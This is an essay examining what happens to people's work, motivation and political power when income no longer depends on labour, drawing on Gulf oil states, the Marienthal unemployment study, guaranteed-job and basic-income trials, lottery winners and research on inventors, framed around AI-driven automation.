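In Kuwait and Qatar, roughly four out of five working citizens work for the government or a state-owned company. Some do essential work, such as teaching or medicine, but ministries also employ far more people than they need. The salaries are partly a way to hand out oil money. Migrants do most of the work in private companies, from construction to accounting. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, they make up nearly nine tenths of the population.

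Citizens may stay out of private firms because the government pays them more, even if their work has value. Suppose a shop can hire a migrant for $500 a month and a ministry offers a citizen $3,000. The shop has no reason to match that offer, so the citizen works for the ministry. If he trained as a surgeon or pipeline engineer, a private employer would pay him for his skills. He isn't obsolete, because he could earn a living without the ministry job.

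The offer of a secure post can still weaken the incentive to learn, because people who need only a degree to get the post have reason to earn it with as little effort as possible. In a 2019 international mathematics test with a scale midpoint of 500, pupils of about fourteen in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia scored around 400, while those in poorer Kazakhstan and Turkey scored nearly 500. But pupils in Egypt and Morocco, which have far less oil income, did about as badly as the Kuwaitis and Saudis, so oil may not be the main cause. School attendance is not a problem, and women outnumber men at university in most Gulf countries.

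The Gulf also has large private businesses, but many depend on government contracts or on licences to import foreign goods. Until 2021, a foreigner who opened a company in the United Arab Emirates outside special zones usually needed a local partner with 51% of the shares. This rule let some citizens collect fees for their citizenship without doing any of the company's work.

Citizens do respond when the rules change. In 2011 Saudi Arabia began to penalise private firms that employed too few Saudis. Jennifer Peck estimates in *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (2017) that the policy added 63,000 private jobs for Saudis within 16 months, but also led about 11,000 firms to close. Between 2017 and 2022, as the government lifted restrictions on women, the share of Saudi women working or looking for work roughly doubled. Law and custom had kept many of these women at home, rather than a loss of the will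 to work during decades of oil wealth.

The Gulf is therefore weaker evidence about lost motivation than one might expect, because a citizen gives up his government salary if he starts a company or joins a private firm. An unconditional cash payment would not discourage private work in this way, although a citizen who received one might still decide to work less.

The political lesson, that being needed does not necessarily protect people, is clearer. The Gulf economies would stop without migrants, yet migrants have the fewest rights, while citizens contribute much less labour and receive most of the benefits. Under the sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay depends on his employer, and for a long time he usually needed the employer's permission to change jobs. Several countries have loosened these rules, but a government can still deport strikers and recruit replacements from a poorer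 country. Employers need the work but can replace the individual worker, as was the case with the South African miners of 1987.

However, rulers can deny or revoke citizenship. Kuwait has about 100,000 stateless residents, the Bidoon, many from families that failed to register when the country became independent. From the 1980s the government took away much of their access to public jobs and schools. In 2024 the emir suspended parliament, and since then his government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. People who live on what the state owes its citizens can lose everything if the government changes who counts as a citizen.

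### How far the comparison with automation goes

Oil and advanced automation can both give whoever controls them a large income without the cooperation of most of the population. A ruler with such an income gains less from funding schools and clinics. The "intelligence curse", an argument about AI, is named for this similarity.

Every oil state has still needed people to drill the wells, repair the pipelines and guard the palace. Qaboos needed British officers and, from late 1972, Iranian troops to win his war. Obiang long relied on Moroccan bodyguards. Foreign soldiers may be less likely than local ones to side with a crowd, but they can go home or demand more money, and their own governments have a say in what they do. Machines that could police a country would remove this check on rulers.

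Rulers of oil states also need customers. For most of the oil age, those customers have been countries whose economies depended on human work, and they supplied the rulers with medicines, engineers and weapons as well as money. Foreign buyers rarely demanded better treatment of the rulers' people, but they could impose sanctions. If automation made most people obsolete everywhere, there might be no outside economy that still depended on its people.

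Oil also runs out, or the world may stop buying it. A ruler who expects this has a reason to educate people whose taxes he may need in thirty years, and several Gulf governments cite the eventual loss of oil income as a reason for their reforms. Andersen and colleagues found more democracy after oil production declined, but income from machines might not decline in the same way, since their owners could spend some of it on building more machines.

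Ordinary people in oil states usually keep whatever livelihood they had before the oil. A farmer in Equatorial Guinea whose government ignores him can still grow cassava and sell some of it in town. An economically obsolete person without land would have no such livelihood, and could starve if his government ignored him too.

One more hopeful difference is that automation could produce far more than any oil field, which would make generosity cheaper. Paying everyone $8,000 a year would take all of a country's income if it averaged $8,000 a person, but only a tenth if it averaged $80,000. In Eibl and Hertog's account, threatened rulers gave more when they had oil because giving cost them less. But those rulers could also afford more police, and in Oman the schools came only after a rebellion and a coup. The left-wing movements that had threatened Oman's government had virtually disappeared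 by the late 1970s, but it kept paying for the schools and other public services.

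## Marienthal, a village that lost its work

The cotton mill in Marienthal, an Austrian factory village some twenty miles from Vienna, shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930, and most of the villagers lost their jobs within a few months. Researchers who arrived two years later found that the villagers had also given up many activities they now had more time for. A Kuwaiti who shows no interest in private business may be protecting a good government salary, but the villagers had no such salary to protect.

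### Sixty-six pounds of notes

In *Marienthal* (first published in German in 1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel counted 478 families in the village in January 1932. Nobody had a job in 367 of them. Another 93 had at least one member in work, most of them in Vienna, and 18 lived on pensions or other allowances.

Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel were young social scientists in Vienna. Their team spent about 120 working days in the village and took 66 pounds of notes. They opened a file on every family and recorded the life histories of 62 people. Eighty people filled in a sheet showing how they had spent a day, and about forty families wrote down their meals for a week. The team also gathered figures that nobody had collected for research, such as library loans and club memberships.

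Every researcher had to help the villagers as well as observe them. Some handed out clothes, while others gave medical advice or taught dressmaking. This won people's trust, but it also gave families hoping for a winter coat a reason to look needy.

Near the end of the researchers' stay, somebody noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often. The researchers hid and timed them with a stopwatch. They concluded that the women were unpaid rather than unemployed, because running a household still filled their day. The men had trouble saying how they had spent their hours, and one wrote on his time sheet that in the meantime midday came around.

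### What people gave up and what they kept

Before the factory closed, Marienthal was known in the area for its dances, and people regularly went to the theatre in Vienna. Afterwards they could no longer afford such trips, but they also neglected things that cost little or nothing. The park opposite the factory became overgrown, although almost everyone had time to look after it. The library abolished its borrowing fee and acquired more books, yet lending fell by half.

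| Activity | Period | Change | Cost to unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library loans | 1929–31 | −49% | free |
| Subscriptions to the *Arbeiterzeitung*, a serious socialist daily | 1927–30 | −60% | 4 groschen a copy |
| Subscriptions to the *Kleine Blatt*, a lighter socialist paper | 1927–30 | −27% | 10 groschen a copy |
| Social Democratic Party membership | 1927–31 | −33% | nominal fee |
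| German nationalist athletics club | 1927–31 | −52% | nominal fee |
| Workers' cycling club | 1927–31 | none | nominal fee; included insurance |
| Social Democratic cremation society | 1927–31 | +19% | nominal fee; covered funeral costs |

The villagers still had some motivation. Of the 478 families, 392 rented an allotment, and about 180 people bred rabbits. Some men walked for hours to badly paid factory jobs. About fifty women came to the dressmaking course, which was so popular that the team extended it.

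People went on working hard at whatever fed or clothed the family, but they gave up reading, acting and politics, which matter more to the question of lost potential. The young were affected too. When the researchers offered a prize for the best essay on "How I see my future", hardly anyone entered. The researchers also noticed a big difference between apprentices and young people without work.

### Four kinds of household

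After visiting about a hundred homes, the team sorted families by their attitude:

- Unbroken families kept the home in good order, made plans and still expected something of the future.
- Resigned families also looked after the home and the children, but had stopped planning and wanted very little. This was the most common attitude.
- Families in despair kept up their households too, but felt hopeless and often compared their lives bitterly with the past.
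- Apathetic families had let go of everything, including the care of their children.

Families with more income tended to have better morale. To compare families of different sizes, Jahoda and colleagues counted a man as one unit, a woman as 0.8 and a child as 0.6. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per unit, while those in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25.

But three of the families described in detail had almost identical incomes, about one schilling a day per unit, and ended up in different groups. In the unbroken family, the father held a political post and neighbours constantly came to him for advice. In the resigned family, the father went for walks and played cards, and said one could get along like this too. The father in the despairing family had been ambitious and sure of his abilities. He had written 130 job applications in a year without a reply, and now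 spent half the day in bed.

These cases suggest that having something to do for other people helps, although a man who stays cheerful may also be more likely to keep such a role. The four types are rather rough. Lazarsfeld admitted in 1971 that the team had developed them by intuition and probably never had a good sampling method.

### Did apathy weaken political resistance?

Political life in Marienthal became quieter after the village lost its work, although many socialists had expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel. Marienthal had looked like a good candidate for rebellion, since its entire workforce had joined a big textile strike in 1925. Fist fights after party meetings had once been common, but the worst incident in the 1932 election campaign was somebody destroying a few posters.

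The newspaper figures are the best evidence that people lost interest in politics and were not just saving money. The *Arbeiterzeitung* cost unemployed readers less than half as much as the *Kleine Blatt* but lost a much larger share of its subscribers. A local party official said he used to read every line of the *Arbeiterzeitung* but now flipped through it and threw it away.

Their opinions hardly changed. The Social Democrats won 80% of the village's votes in 1929 and 1930 and 79% in 1932. Turnout stayed above 90%, but voting was compulsory, so turnout is weak evidence of enthusiasm. A party can keep its votes while losing the people who organise meetings and protests. Only seven of the Young Socialist Workers' 37 members were unemployed, and one of the group's officers gave up politics altogether when he lost his job.

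Apathy may not fully explain why people in Marienthal went to fewer meetings. A union member can threaten to stop work, but the villagers no longer had an employer to threaten, so staying away may have been sensible. The membership figures are also limited evidence of apathy, because they start two years before the closure, some members moved away, and there is no similar village with a working factory to compare them with.

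Politics became calmer in Marienthal after people lost their work, but Jahoda and colleagues remarked that Germany was going the opposite way. They thought the village might be peaceful because everyone there shared the same fate. Lazarsfeld later suggested that the Nazis had gained support partly by taking unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. He offered no evidence for this, but if he was right, idle people may be slow to organise themselves and still easy for others to recruit. He also co-wrote a 1938 review of more than a hundred studies from the Depression. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) reports that this literature generally found apathy rather than radicalisation.

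In 1934 the Austrian government defeated a workers' uprising and banned the Social Democrats' organisations. Nobody can tell from one village whether unemployment had weakened the resistance.

### Poverty, relief rules, stigma and idleness

The villagers were very poor. Families on relief had about a quarter of a normal wage, and one family of seven spent 43 of its 49 schillings a fortnight on food. The day before relief money arrived, 19 of 38 schoolchildren brought dry bread or nothing for lunch, compared with two the day after. Hungry people tire easily, and some of what looked like apathy may have been an attempt to save money. The man who spent half the day in bed said he did it to save on breakfast and heating.

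Relief also ran out. Regular payments lasted 20 to 30 weeks, followed by a smaller emergency payment for another 22 to 52 weeks. After that the state paid nothing. In January 1932 only nine of the 367 families without work received no payment, but others knew that their payments might end too.

The relief rules also kept people idle. Anyone who did any paid work could lose their relief. The authorities took it away from a man who had earned a little by playing the mouth organ, and from a woman who delivered milk and kept some for her children. A family could lose weeks of support for a day's wages. Neighbours informed on each other. The authorities received 28 denunciations in 1930–31, compared with nine in the two years before, and only seven of the 28 were true.

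Stigma probably explains less in Marienthal than elsewhere, since hardly anyone there had a job and could look down on those without one. In ordinary towns it seems to matter a good deal. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired and were no longer expected to have a job.

The best evidence that idleness itself did harm comes from comparing husbands and wives. They shared an income and ate the same bad food, but the wives had more to do and did not drift through the day as their husbands did. But housework didn't replace everything the wives had got from factory work. One woman said she had worked harder at the factory but liked the life because she wasn't stuck in one place.

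Jahoda later turned such observations into a theory, set out in *Employment and Unemployment* (1982). She argued that a job gives people five things besides pay:

- a structure for the day
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a part in some shared purpose
- a recognised place in society
- a reason to be active

People can find each of these elsewhere, for example in a choir or a political party. But someone with a job gets them without having to arrange anything, even if the job is dull. When Jahoda went back to Marienthal in late 1933, Austria's new authoritarian rulers were pushing unemployed people into a work service. She detested the government, but she took these benefits of work seriously enough to support the policy, arguing that only work of some kind could counter the resignation of the unemployed.

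The psychologist David Fryer objected that Jahoda's theory portrays people as too passive and understates the importance of money. In his view, people want to plan and shape their own lives, but poverty and insecurity stop them. An unemployed man who can't afford shoes, for example, will not join a choir. Both explanations fit Marienthal, where people lost their wages and their daily routine together. However, Fryer would expect people who have a secure income but no job to cope much better than Jahoda would expect them to.

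### Guaranteed jobs in the same place

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job there to everyone who had been out of work for at least a year, and to people unemployed for nine months who seemed likely to reach a year. They had to attend about eight weeks of training. They could refuse the job afterwards, but none did. Some went to private employers, usually with a wage subsidy. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens or helped old people. The pay was at least the minimum for the occupation, around €1,500 a month.

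Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme so that they could measure its effects. They sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of similar people and randomly chose one person in each pair to start work in December 2020. The others waited until April 2021. Kasy and Lehner surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the first group was working.

By then the first group had been employed for 53% of the days since the programme began, and the second for 6%. Average income was €1,280 a month in the first group and €888 in the second. The other results are on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column gives the chance of seeing a difference at least this large in favour of the first group if the programme had no effect.

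| Outcome | Working | Waiting | Chance if no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic security | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.4% |
| Benefits of work (Jahoda's five and money) | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.1% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 2.9% |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3.3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 5.7% |
| Social inclusion | 0.76 | 0.52 | 8.3% |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 15.7% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17.3% |
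| Freedom from depression symptoms | 0.69 | 0.64 | 31.1% |

The combined result for the benefits of work is strong, but the results for the separate parts of Jahoda's theory are weaker. The improvement in time structure, the most famous theme of the original study, could easily be due to chance. Only about 42 people answered these questions, so the survey could have missed real effects of moderate size. The test also counts only differences in the expected direction. Allowing for harm would roughly double the percentages, and the results for wellbeing and recognition would then narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

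The waiting group had begun training and expected jobs soon, so it was not typical of the unemployed. For this reason, Kasy and Lehner also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. Compared with these people, the waiting group already rated its social status higher and reported a better change in wellbeing. The training or the prospect of a job seems to have helped before the work started, whereas hardly anyone in Marienthal in 1932 expected things to improve.

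A year later the participants were still well ahead of people in the other towns on the benefits of work, by 0.13 points, although the gap in income was only about €136 a month. This suggests that money was not the only thing that helped. But only 30% of those approached in the other towns answered the second survey, and they may differ from those who didn't. Social inclusion was not clearly better in this comparison.

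A third comparison, with a weighted average of similar towns, showed a sharp fall in long-term unemployment and no sign that the programme had pushed other people out of work. Spending on benefits and employment programmes rose from €850 to €1,092 a month per participant.

The social enterprise resembled the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps in *Player Piano*, since public money paid for most of the work, but its participants did not share the misery of Vonnegut's men. The organisers took care to fit the jobs to people's skills and health, and let them propose projects of their own. The enterprise also provided just a few dozen jobs in a town where most adults had ordinary ones. If the state created jobs to keep nearly everyone busy, those jobs might bring less recognition.

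The programme raised people's incomes and gave them work at the same time, so its results can't fully separate the effects of the two. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated them by giving some Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh paid work and others the same amount of money without work. Work improved the refugees' wellbeing substantially more than money alone, and 66% of those given work were willing to continue for a while without pay. But the refugees were poor and had little else to do in the camp, so people with money and the freedom to choose how to spend their days might miss work less.

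## Income without the need to work

The villagers of Marienthal lost their work and most of their income at the same time. Other researchers have studied people who gained an income they could keep whether or not they worked. Most of these people went on working, though usually a little less than before.

### Two trials

From November 2020 to October 2023, two American non-profits paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month with no conditions. The recipients lived in and around Dallas and Chicago, were 21 to 40 years old when they joined, and had household incomes averaging about $29,900. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month, and participants were assigned to the two groups at random. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) draws on surveys of both groups, employers' reports to the state and a phone app on which people logged their days. People usually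 call this the OpenResearch study, after the organisation behind it.

About two million people applied for the German trial, the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen ("basic income pilot project"). It paid €1,200 a month for three years, starting in June 2021. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, 122 people received the money, which came from about 140,000 private donors. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 recipients with 1,580 people who received no basic income. Everyone in both groups was between 21 and 40, lived alone and had an income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month when they applied.

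The table shows how recipients' work changed relative to the comparison group. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years |
| Recipients in the analysis | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | 2,000 | 1,580 |
| Share in work, percentage points | −3.9 (−7.2 to −0.6) | −0.3 (−5.2 to 4.6) |
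| Hours worked a week | −1.4 (−2.6 to −0.2) | −1.35 (−3.3 to 0.6) |

The Americans earned about $1,800 a year less than they would have without the money. Leisure took up most of the time they gained. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small increases in the time they spent on childcare, exercise or improving themselves.

The trials found little sign that people use cash payments to hold out for a better job, to train or to start a business, as supporters often argue they will. American recipients who were out of work stayed out for about 8.6 months at a time instead of 7.8, but the jobs they took were no better. Their wages hardly changed, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were more likely to be looking for work, especially towards the end of the trial, but they seem to have sent fewer applications. The German recipients, most of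 whom already had jobs, also applied for fewer new ones.

American recipients had more ideas for businesses and were more willing to take financial risks. They were not clearly more likely to start a business, although the data can't rule out an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points, and the gap seemed to widen over time. The businesses were small. One person, for example, bought a vending machine for their apartment block. Among German recipients, the share who were self-employed barely changed.

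Neither trial showed a clear effect on education. In the American trial, recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more, and older recipients may have studied less. In the German trial, the share of recipients in training or education rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results are some evidence that bears on whether people keep producing, but almost none on whether they keep inventing. A group of 1,000 recipients will include hardly any inventors, and average working hours can't show whether those few kept inventing.

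The effects on wellbeing differed more than the effects on work. The Americans were happier in the first year, but most of the improvement had gone by the second. WU Vienna, one of the universities behind the German trial, reports significant gains in life satisfaction and mental wellbeing. Savings may be part of the reason. In *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues found that the Germans saved about a third of the money, whereas the Americans ended up with no more wealth than the comparison group and perhaps slightly more debt. Savings might keep reassuring people after the novelty of a monthly payment wears off. But the two groups also differed in income, family life and much else, so this is only a guess.

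### Why the results on work seem to disagree

WU Vienna stresses that Germans who received free money did not withdraw from the labour market, while Vivalt and colleagues describe a moderate reduction in work among American recipients. These descriptions do not establish that only the Americans cut back, because people can work less without leaving the labour market.

Hours worked, however, fell by almost the same amount in both trials. The American result is statistically significant and the German one isn't, largely because the German trial had about a tenth as many recipients. The German trial's uncertainty range for the effect on employment includes the American fall of 3.9 points. Both results are compatible with a small reduction in work, but the German trial was too small to establish much more.

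People seem to have cut back on work differently in the two countries. In the United States, the drop came mainly from people having no job. In Germany, the share in full-time work fell by about five points while the share in part-time work rose by about three, though chance could explain either change.

The jobs available may explain some of this. American low-paid jobs often have fixed hours, and 44% of the participants who were working at the start would have preferred more hours or fewer. Many German employees have a legal right to shorter hours, so they can cut back without resigning. The German and American participants also differed. Nearly all the Germans were working when the trial began, and they lived alone, so they had no partner's wage to rely on. Only 58% of the Americans had a job at the start, and a third lived with a partner.

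Conditions also mattered within the United States. Recipients in Texas reduced their work much more than those in Illinois. Living costs were lower in Texas and jobs were growing faster, so the money bought more and leaving a job was less risky. Vivalt and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the two places differ in other ways.

Smaller American trials have had more favourable results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of recipients in work by 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the pilots paid at least 500 people, and small trials can easily miss a reduction of the size found in Texas and Illinois.

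*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment, partly because full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of programmes. Its evidence mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. The OpenResearch figures show why a proper comparison group matters. Average household income in the comparison group rose from about $30,000 to about $48,000 during the study, while recipients' household income rose to about $44,000 before counting the payments. On this measure, the payments reduced recipients' other income by about $4,000, but looking only at recipients would suggest that the payments had increased it by nearly half.

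### Lottery prizes and the Alaska dividend

A payment that lasts three years is a poor test of a lifelong income, because somebody who leaves a job in the second year will probably need another in the fourth. In Germany, recipients worked less mainly in the middle of the trial, and some American recipients seem to have caught up near the end. Lottery winners can make their winnings last much longer.

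In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues matched about 200,000 Swedish lottery players to official records. They compared people who had faced the same odds but won different amounts, so the differences in their winnings were due to luck. A prize of a million kronor, or about $140,000, reduced work by 1.3 hours a week, roughly 4% of the average. The share of people in work fell by only two percentage points.

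The winners cut back on work almost at once, and the effect on their earnings lasted more than ten years. They did not switch employers or occupations more often than other players. Their income from self-employment fell by 7.7% of the average for each million kronor won, which is evidence against the idea that money frees people to become entrepreneurs. Several earlier studies found that windfalls lead more people to work for themselves, so the question remains open.

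Some of the Swedish prizes paid 10,000 to 50,000 kronor (about $1,400 to $7,000) a month for ten to fifty years, which is close to a generous guaranteed income. Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' behaviour followed much the same pattern whether they received monthly instalments or a lump sum.

American lottery winners seem to have cut back more on work. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2024), Mikhail Golosov and colleagues used tax records to estimate that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced earnings from work by about 50 cents, and by more among people who had previously earned more. An older survey of lottery players in Massachusetts put the reduction at only about 11 cents. In the OpenResearch trial, each dollar given reduced the recipient's other income by 16 cents and the household's by 29 cents.

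These figures depend on how one turns a prize into a yearly income. Golosov and colleagues assume that winners save most of a prize and spend it slowly. If winners spend it faster, they have more unearned income in the early years than estimated, and each dollar has a smaller effect on their work.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a much smaller yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*. They found no effect on employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work.

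They suggest that two effects cancel out. Some people work less because they have more money, but people also spend the dividend locally, and shops and restaurants then need more staff. The trials could not detect this extra hiring, since payments to a thousand people scattered over two large regions hardly change how much local businesses sell. The extra hiring would disappear if machines could serve the additional customers more cheaply than people.

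### Hours of work per thousand dollars

To put these results on one scale, divide the hours of work that people gave up in a year by their extra income in thousands of dollars. The American recipients worked 1.4 hours a week less and got $950 a month more than the comparison group, or $11,400 a year. That gives

$$\frac{1.4 \times 52}{11.4} \approx 6.4$$

hours a year for each $1,000. The German calculation is the same except that it uses euros. For Sweden one has to assume how long a prize lasts. If a winner earns 2% interest and spends the $140,000 evenly over 30 years, it provides about $6,250 a year.

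| | Extra income a year | Hours lost a week | Hours lost a year per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trial, recipients only | $11,400 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| American trial, recipients and partners | $11,400 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| German trial | €14,400 | 1.35 | 4.9 |
| Swedish lottery, prize spread over 30 years | $6,250 | 1.3 | 10.8 |

The Swedish figure is the least certain. It drops to about 8 if the winner spends the prize over 20 years, and rises to 24 if the winner spends only the interest. It also uses 2010 prices, when $1,000 bought about a third more than in 2022, so comparing it with the trials overstates the difference.

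Golosov and colleagues measured earnings, so converting their result into hours requires a wage. A loss of 50 cents per dollar is $500 per $1,000, which equals 20 hours of work at $25 an hour or 10 hours at $50. The Alaska study gives no figure for total hours that would allow a comparable calculation.

If these rates held for an income that a person could live on, say $30,000 a year, people would work 192 fewer hours a year at 6.4 hours per $1,000, or about a tenth of a full-time year of 2,000 hours. At 20 hours per $1,000, they would work 600 fewer hours, or nearly a third, so most work would still continue. But the rates may be very different for larger payments, because people might stop working in large numbers once the money covers all their needs. The American payment was $12,000 a year, below the official poverty line even for someone living alone.

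### Cherokee children

The money may help children gain abilities that they use decades later, an effect that working hours don't measure. The best-known evidence comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina. In the mid-1990s the tribe began distributing half the profits of a new casino to its members, whether or not they worked. Each adult soon received about $4,000 a year.

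By chance, researchers had been following 1,420 children in the area since 1993, about a quarter of them American Indian, so they knew how the children had been doing before the money arrived. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Randall Akee and colleagues, 2010) used these records to compare Cherokee children with their non-Indian neighbours, and younger children with older ones, who had spent less time at home with the extra income.

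In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21 and reduced the chance that a 16- or 17-year-old committed a minor crime by 22%. Parents did not work noticeably less. A later study by Akee and others, *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (2018), found that children also had fewer behavioural and emotional problems and became more conscientious and agreeable. Children who had been worst off on these measures gained most. Akee and colleagues think that parents with less to worry about got on better with their children.

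If this is right, a secure income can increase what people are able to do even if it leads them to work slightly less. An extra year of schooling for a poor child is a large gain compared with an adult working an hour or two less each week.

The Cherokee results may not be due to parents' income alone, though. The tribe held each child's share of the profits in trust and paid it out at 18 to those who had finished high school, but at 21 to those who hadn't. This gave teenagers a strong reason to graduate apart from their parents' income. Older Cherokee children faced the same rule but had less money waiting for them, so the rule may account for some of the difference between age groups. The tribe also spent the other half of the profits on public services, and the casino brought jobs.

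The OpenResearch trial did not find similar benefits. Vivalt and colleagues cite a companion study in which parents spent more on their children but reported that the children had more stress and developmental difficulties, perhaps because the parents were watching more closely. But that study covered only three years, while the Cherokee payments continued for the rest of many children's upbringing.

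### Recipients could still go back to work

The people in all these studies lived in places where employers wanted workers. Those in the trials knew when the money would stop, and the American organisers repeatedly reminded their participants in the final year. Someone who expects to need a job soon has good reason to keep up their skills and contacts. Swedish lottery winners were freer to quit working, but they too could go back if they spent the money or got bored.

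Most of the recipients' friends and neighbours presumably still had jobs, which probably affected how the recipients felt about giving up their own. Vivalt and colleagues cite another companion study in which the American recipients came to value work more than the comparison group did, and to think worse of people who didn't work. Nobody knows whether such attitudes would survive in a town where hardly anyone had a job, but if they did, they might make people miserable instead of productive.

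In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, a commentary on AI and wellbeing, Marinescu argues that governments could replace the income from lost jobs more easily than the meaning, and that much depends on whether social norms adapt. As a warning, she points to women, whose satisfaction with life declined over recent decades even as their economic position improved. She suspects this is because society had begun to expect them to succeed both at work and at home.

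Nobody told the recipients in cash studies that their work was no longer needed. A waiter who used the money to drop a shift knew that the restaurant still had customers and would probably take him back. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Marinescu cites, calls the opposite condition the severance problem, in which machines break the link between what people do and what happens in the world, and people lose their sense of achievement. Cash studies measure how many people turn down work that somebody wants from them, so they don't show what people would do if nobody wanted their work. People in that position might devote themselves to gardening and music, or do very little.

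The difference matters most for learning. Cherokee teenagers who stayed in school could expect better-paid jobs afterwards, and so could Americans in their twenties who used the payments to take a course. None of these studies followed children who had enough to live on and grew up knowing that schooling would never get them paid work.

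## Who becomes an inventor

Very few people invent anything, even in a country that rewards it well. According to slides from Brookings (2017), an American think tank, 8.3 in every thousand children of the richest 1% of American parents go on to patent something, compared with 0.84 in every thousand whose parents earn less than the median. If most people became economically obsolete, nearly all of them would be people who wouldn't have invented anything anyway. The loss of inventions would depend on whether the few who do invent continued to do so, and on how many potential inventors already never get the chance.

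### Lost Einsteins

In *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) matched American patent records from 1996 to 2014 to tax returns, which gave them data on about 1.2 million inventors. In a companion paper, *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, they looked up the incomes of the younger inventors' parents and tried to explain why rich children are more likely than poor children to become inventors. The gap also exists for the most cited patents, so rich children aren't just filing more trivial ones.

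Ability could explain part of the gap in invention between rich and poor children. Among New York City schoolchildren, those with maths scores near the top of their third-grade class, at about age eight, were much more likely to become inventors, but only if their parents were well off. Opportunity Insights, Chetty's research group, reports that poor children in the top 5% were no more likely to invent than rich children with below-average scores. Third-grade scores account for about a third of the gap, and eighth-grade scores for about half. Poor children apparently fall behind as they go through school, which is hard to explain by innate talent.

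Contact with inventors seems to matter a great deal. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors while they were young were more likely to become inventors. They also tended to patent in the same class of technology as the adults around them, and for girls this was more likely if those adults were women. Good schools alone would hardly explain this, because they wouldn't steer a girl towards one narrow technology. Bell and colleagues conclude that children follow role models or pick up information from them. But families choose where to move, which could explain part of the effect. Connections could explain some of it too, since a parent who designs medical devices may be able to get a daughter a job designing them.

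The "lost Einsteins" are children who would have made important inventions if they had grown up with this kind of contact. The companion paper estimates that America would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and people from poorer families patented as often as white men from the richest fifth of families. This assumes that the added inventors would be as good as the existing ones and that there would be room for all of them. The estimate also counts only patents, which leave out most of science and many useful ideas.

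Bell and colleagues add that society might not be better off if the lost Einsteins became inventors, because they may already be doing something valuable. With mass obsolescence, nobody would have to leave a useful job to become an inventor, so a rich and generous society could support far more inventors than we do.

It is unclear whether inventors would keep inventing without pay. In Bell and colleagues' model, cutting top tax rates does little for innovation, partly because the best inventors earn so much that they would choose the career anyway. (People whose patents are in the top 1% by citations earn more than $1 million a year on average in their forties.) But these predictions are untested and concern modest changes in pay, whereas an obsolete inventor would lose the whole salary, and probably the laboratory and colleagues too. Children would then have fewer inventors around them to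 copy, so even fewer might become inventors.

### Mathematical talent in poor countries

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, avoid the problem of comparing schools by using the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers from around the world solve the same six problems. They followed all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. High scorers did much better later on. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times more likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, than people with doctorates from the ten best departments.

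Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics than those from rich countries. Agarwal and Gaule report that they also published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations. (These figures are differences in logarithms, so the shortfall in papers is really closer to 29%.)

To estimate the total loss, they multiplied the shortfall for low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries by each group's share of contestants:

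$$0.11 \times 0.337 + 0.23 \times 0.194 + 0.18 \times 0.083 \approx 0.10$$

The contestants as a group could have published about 10% more. Most of the loss comes from middle-income countries, because they sent more contestants.

The study can't establish why this happens. Poor countries have worse universities, but their contestants may also have trained harder to reach the same score, or treated the Olympiad as a way into a well-paid career. Agarwal and Gaule did not find that contestants from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic subjects or in visible jobs in industry, though they had employment data only for medallists. If more of these contestants had become mathematicians, they might also have taken posts from others.

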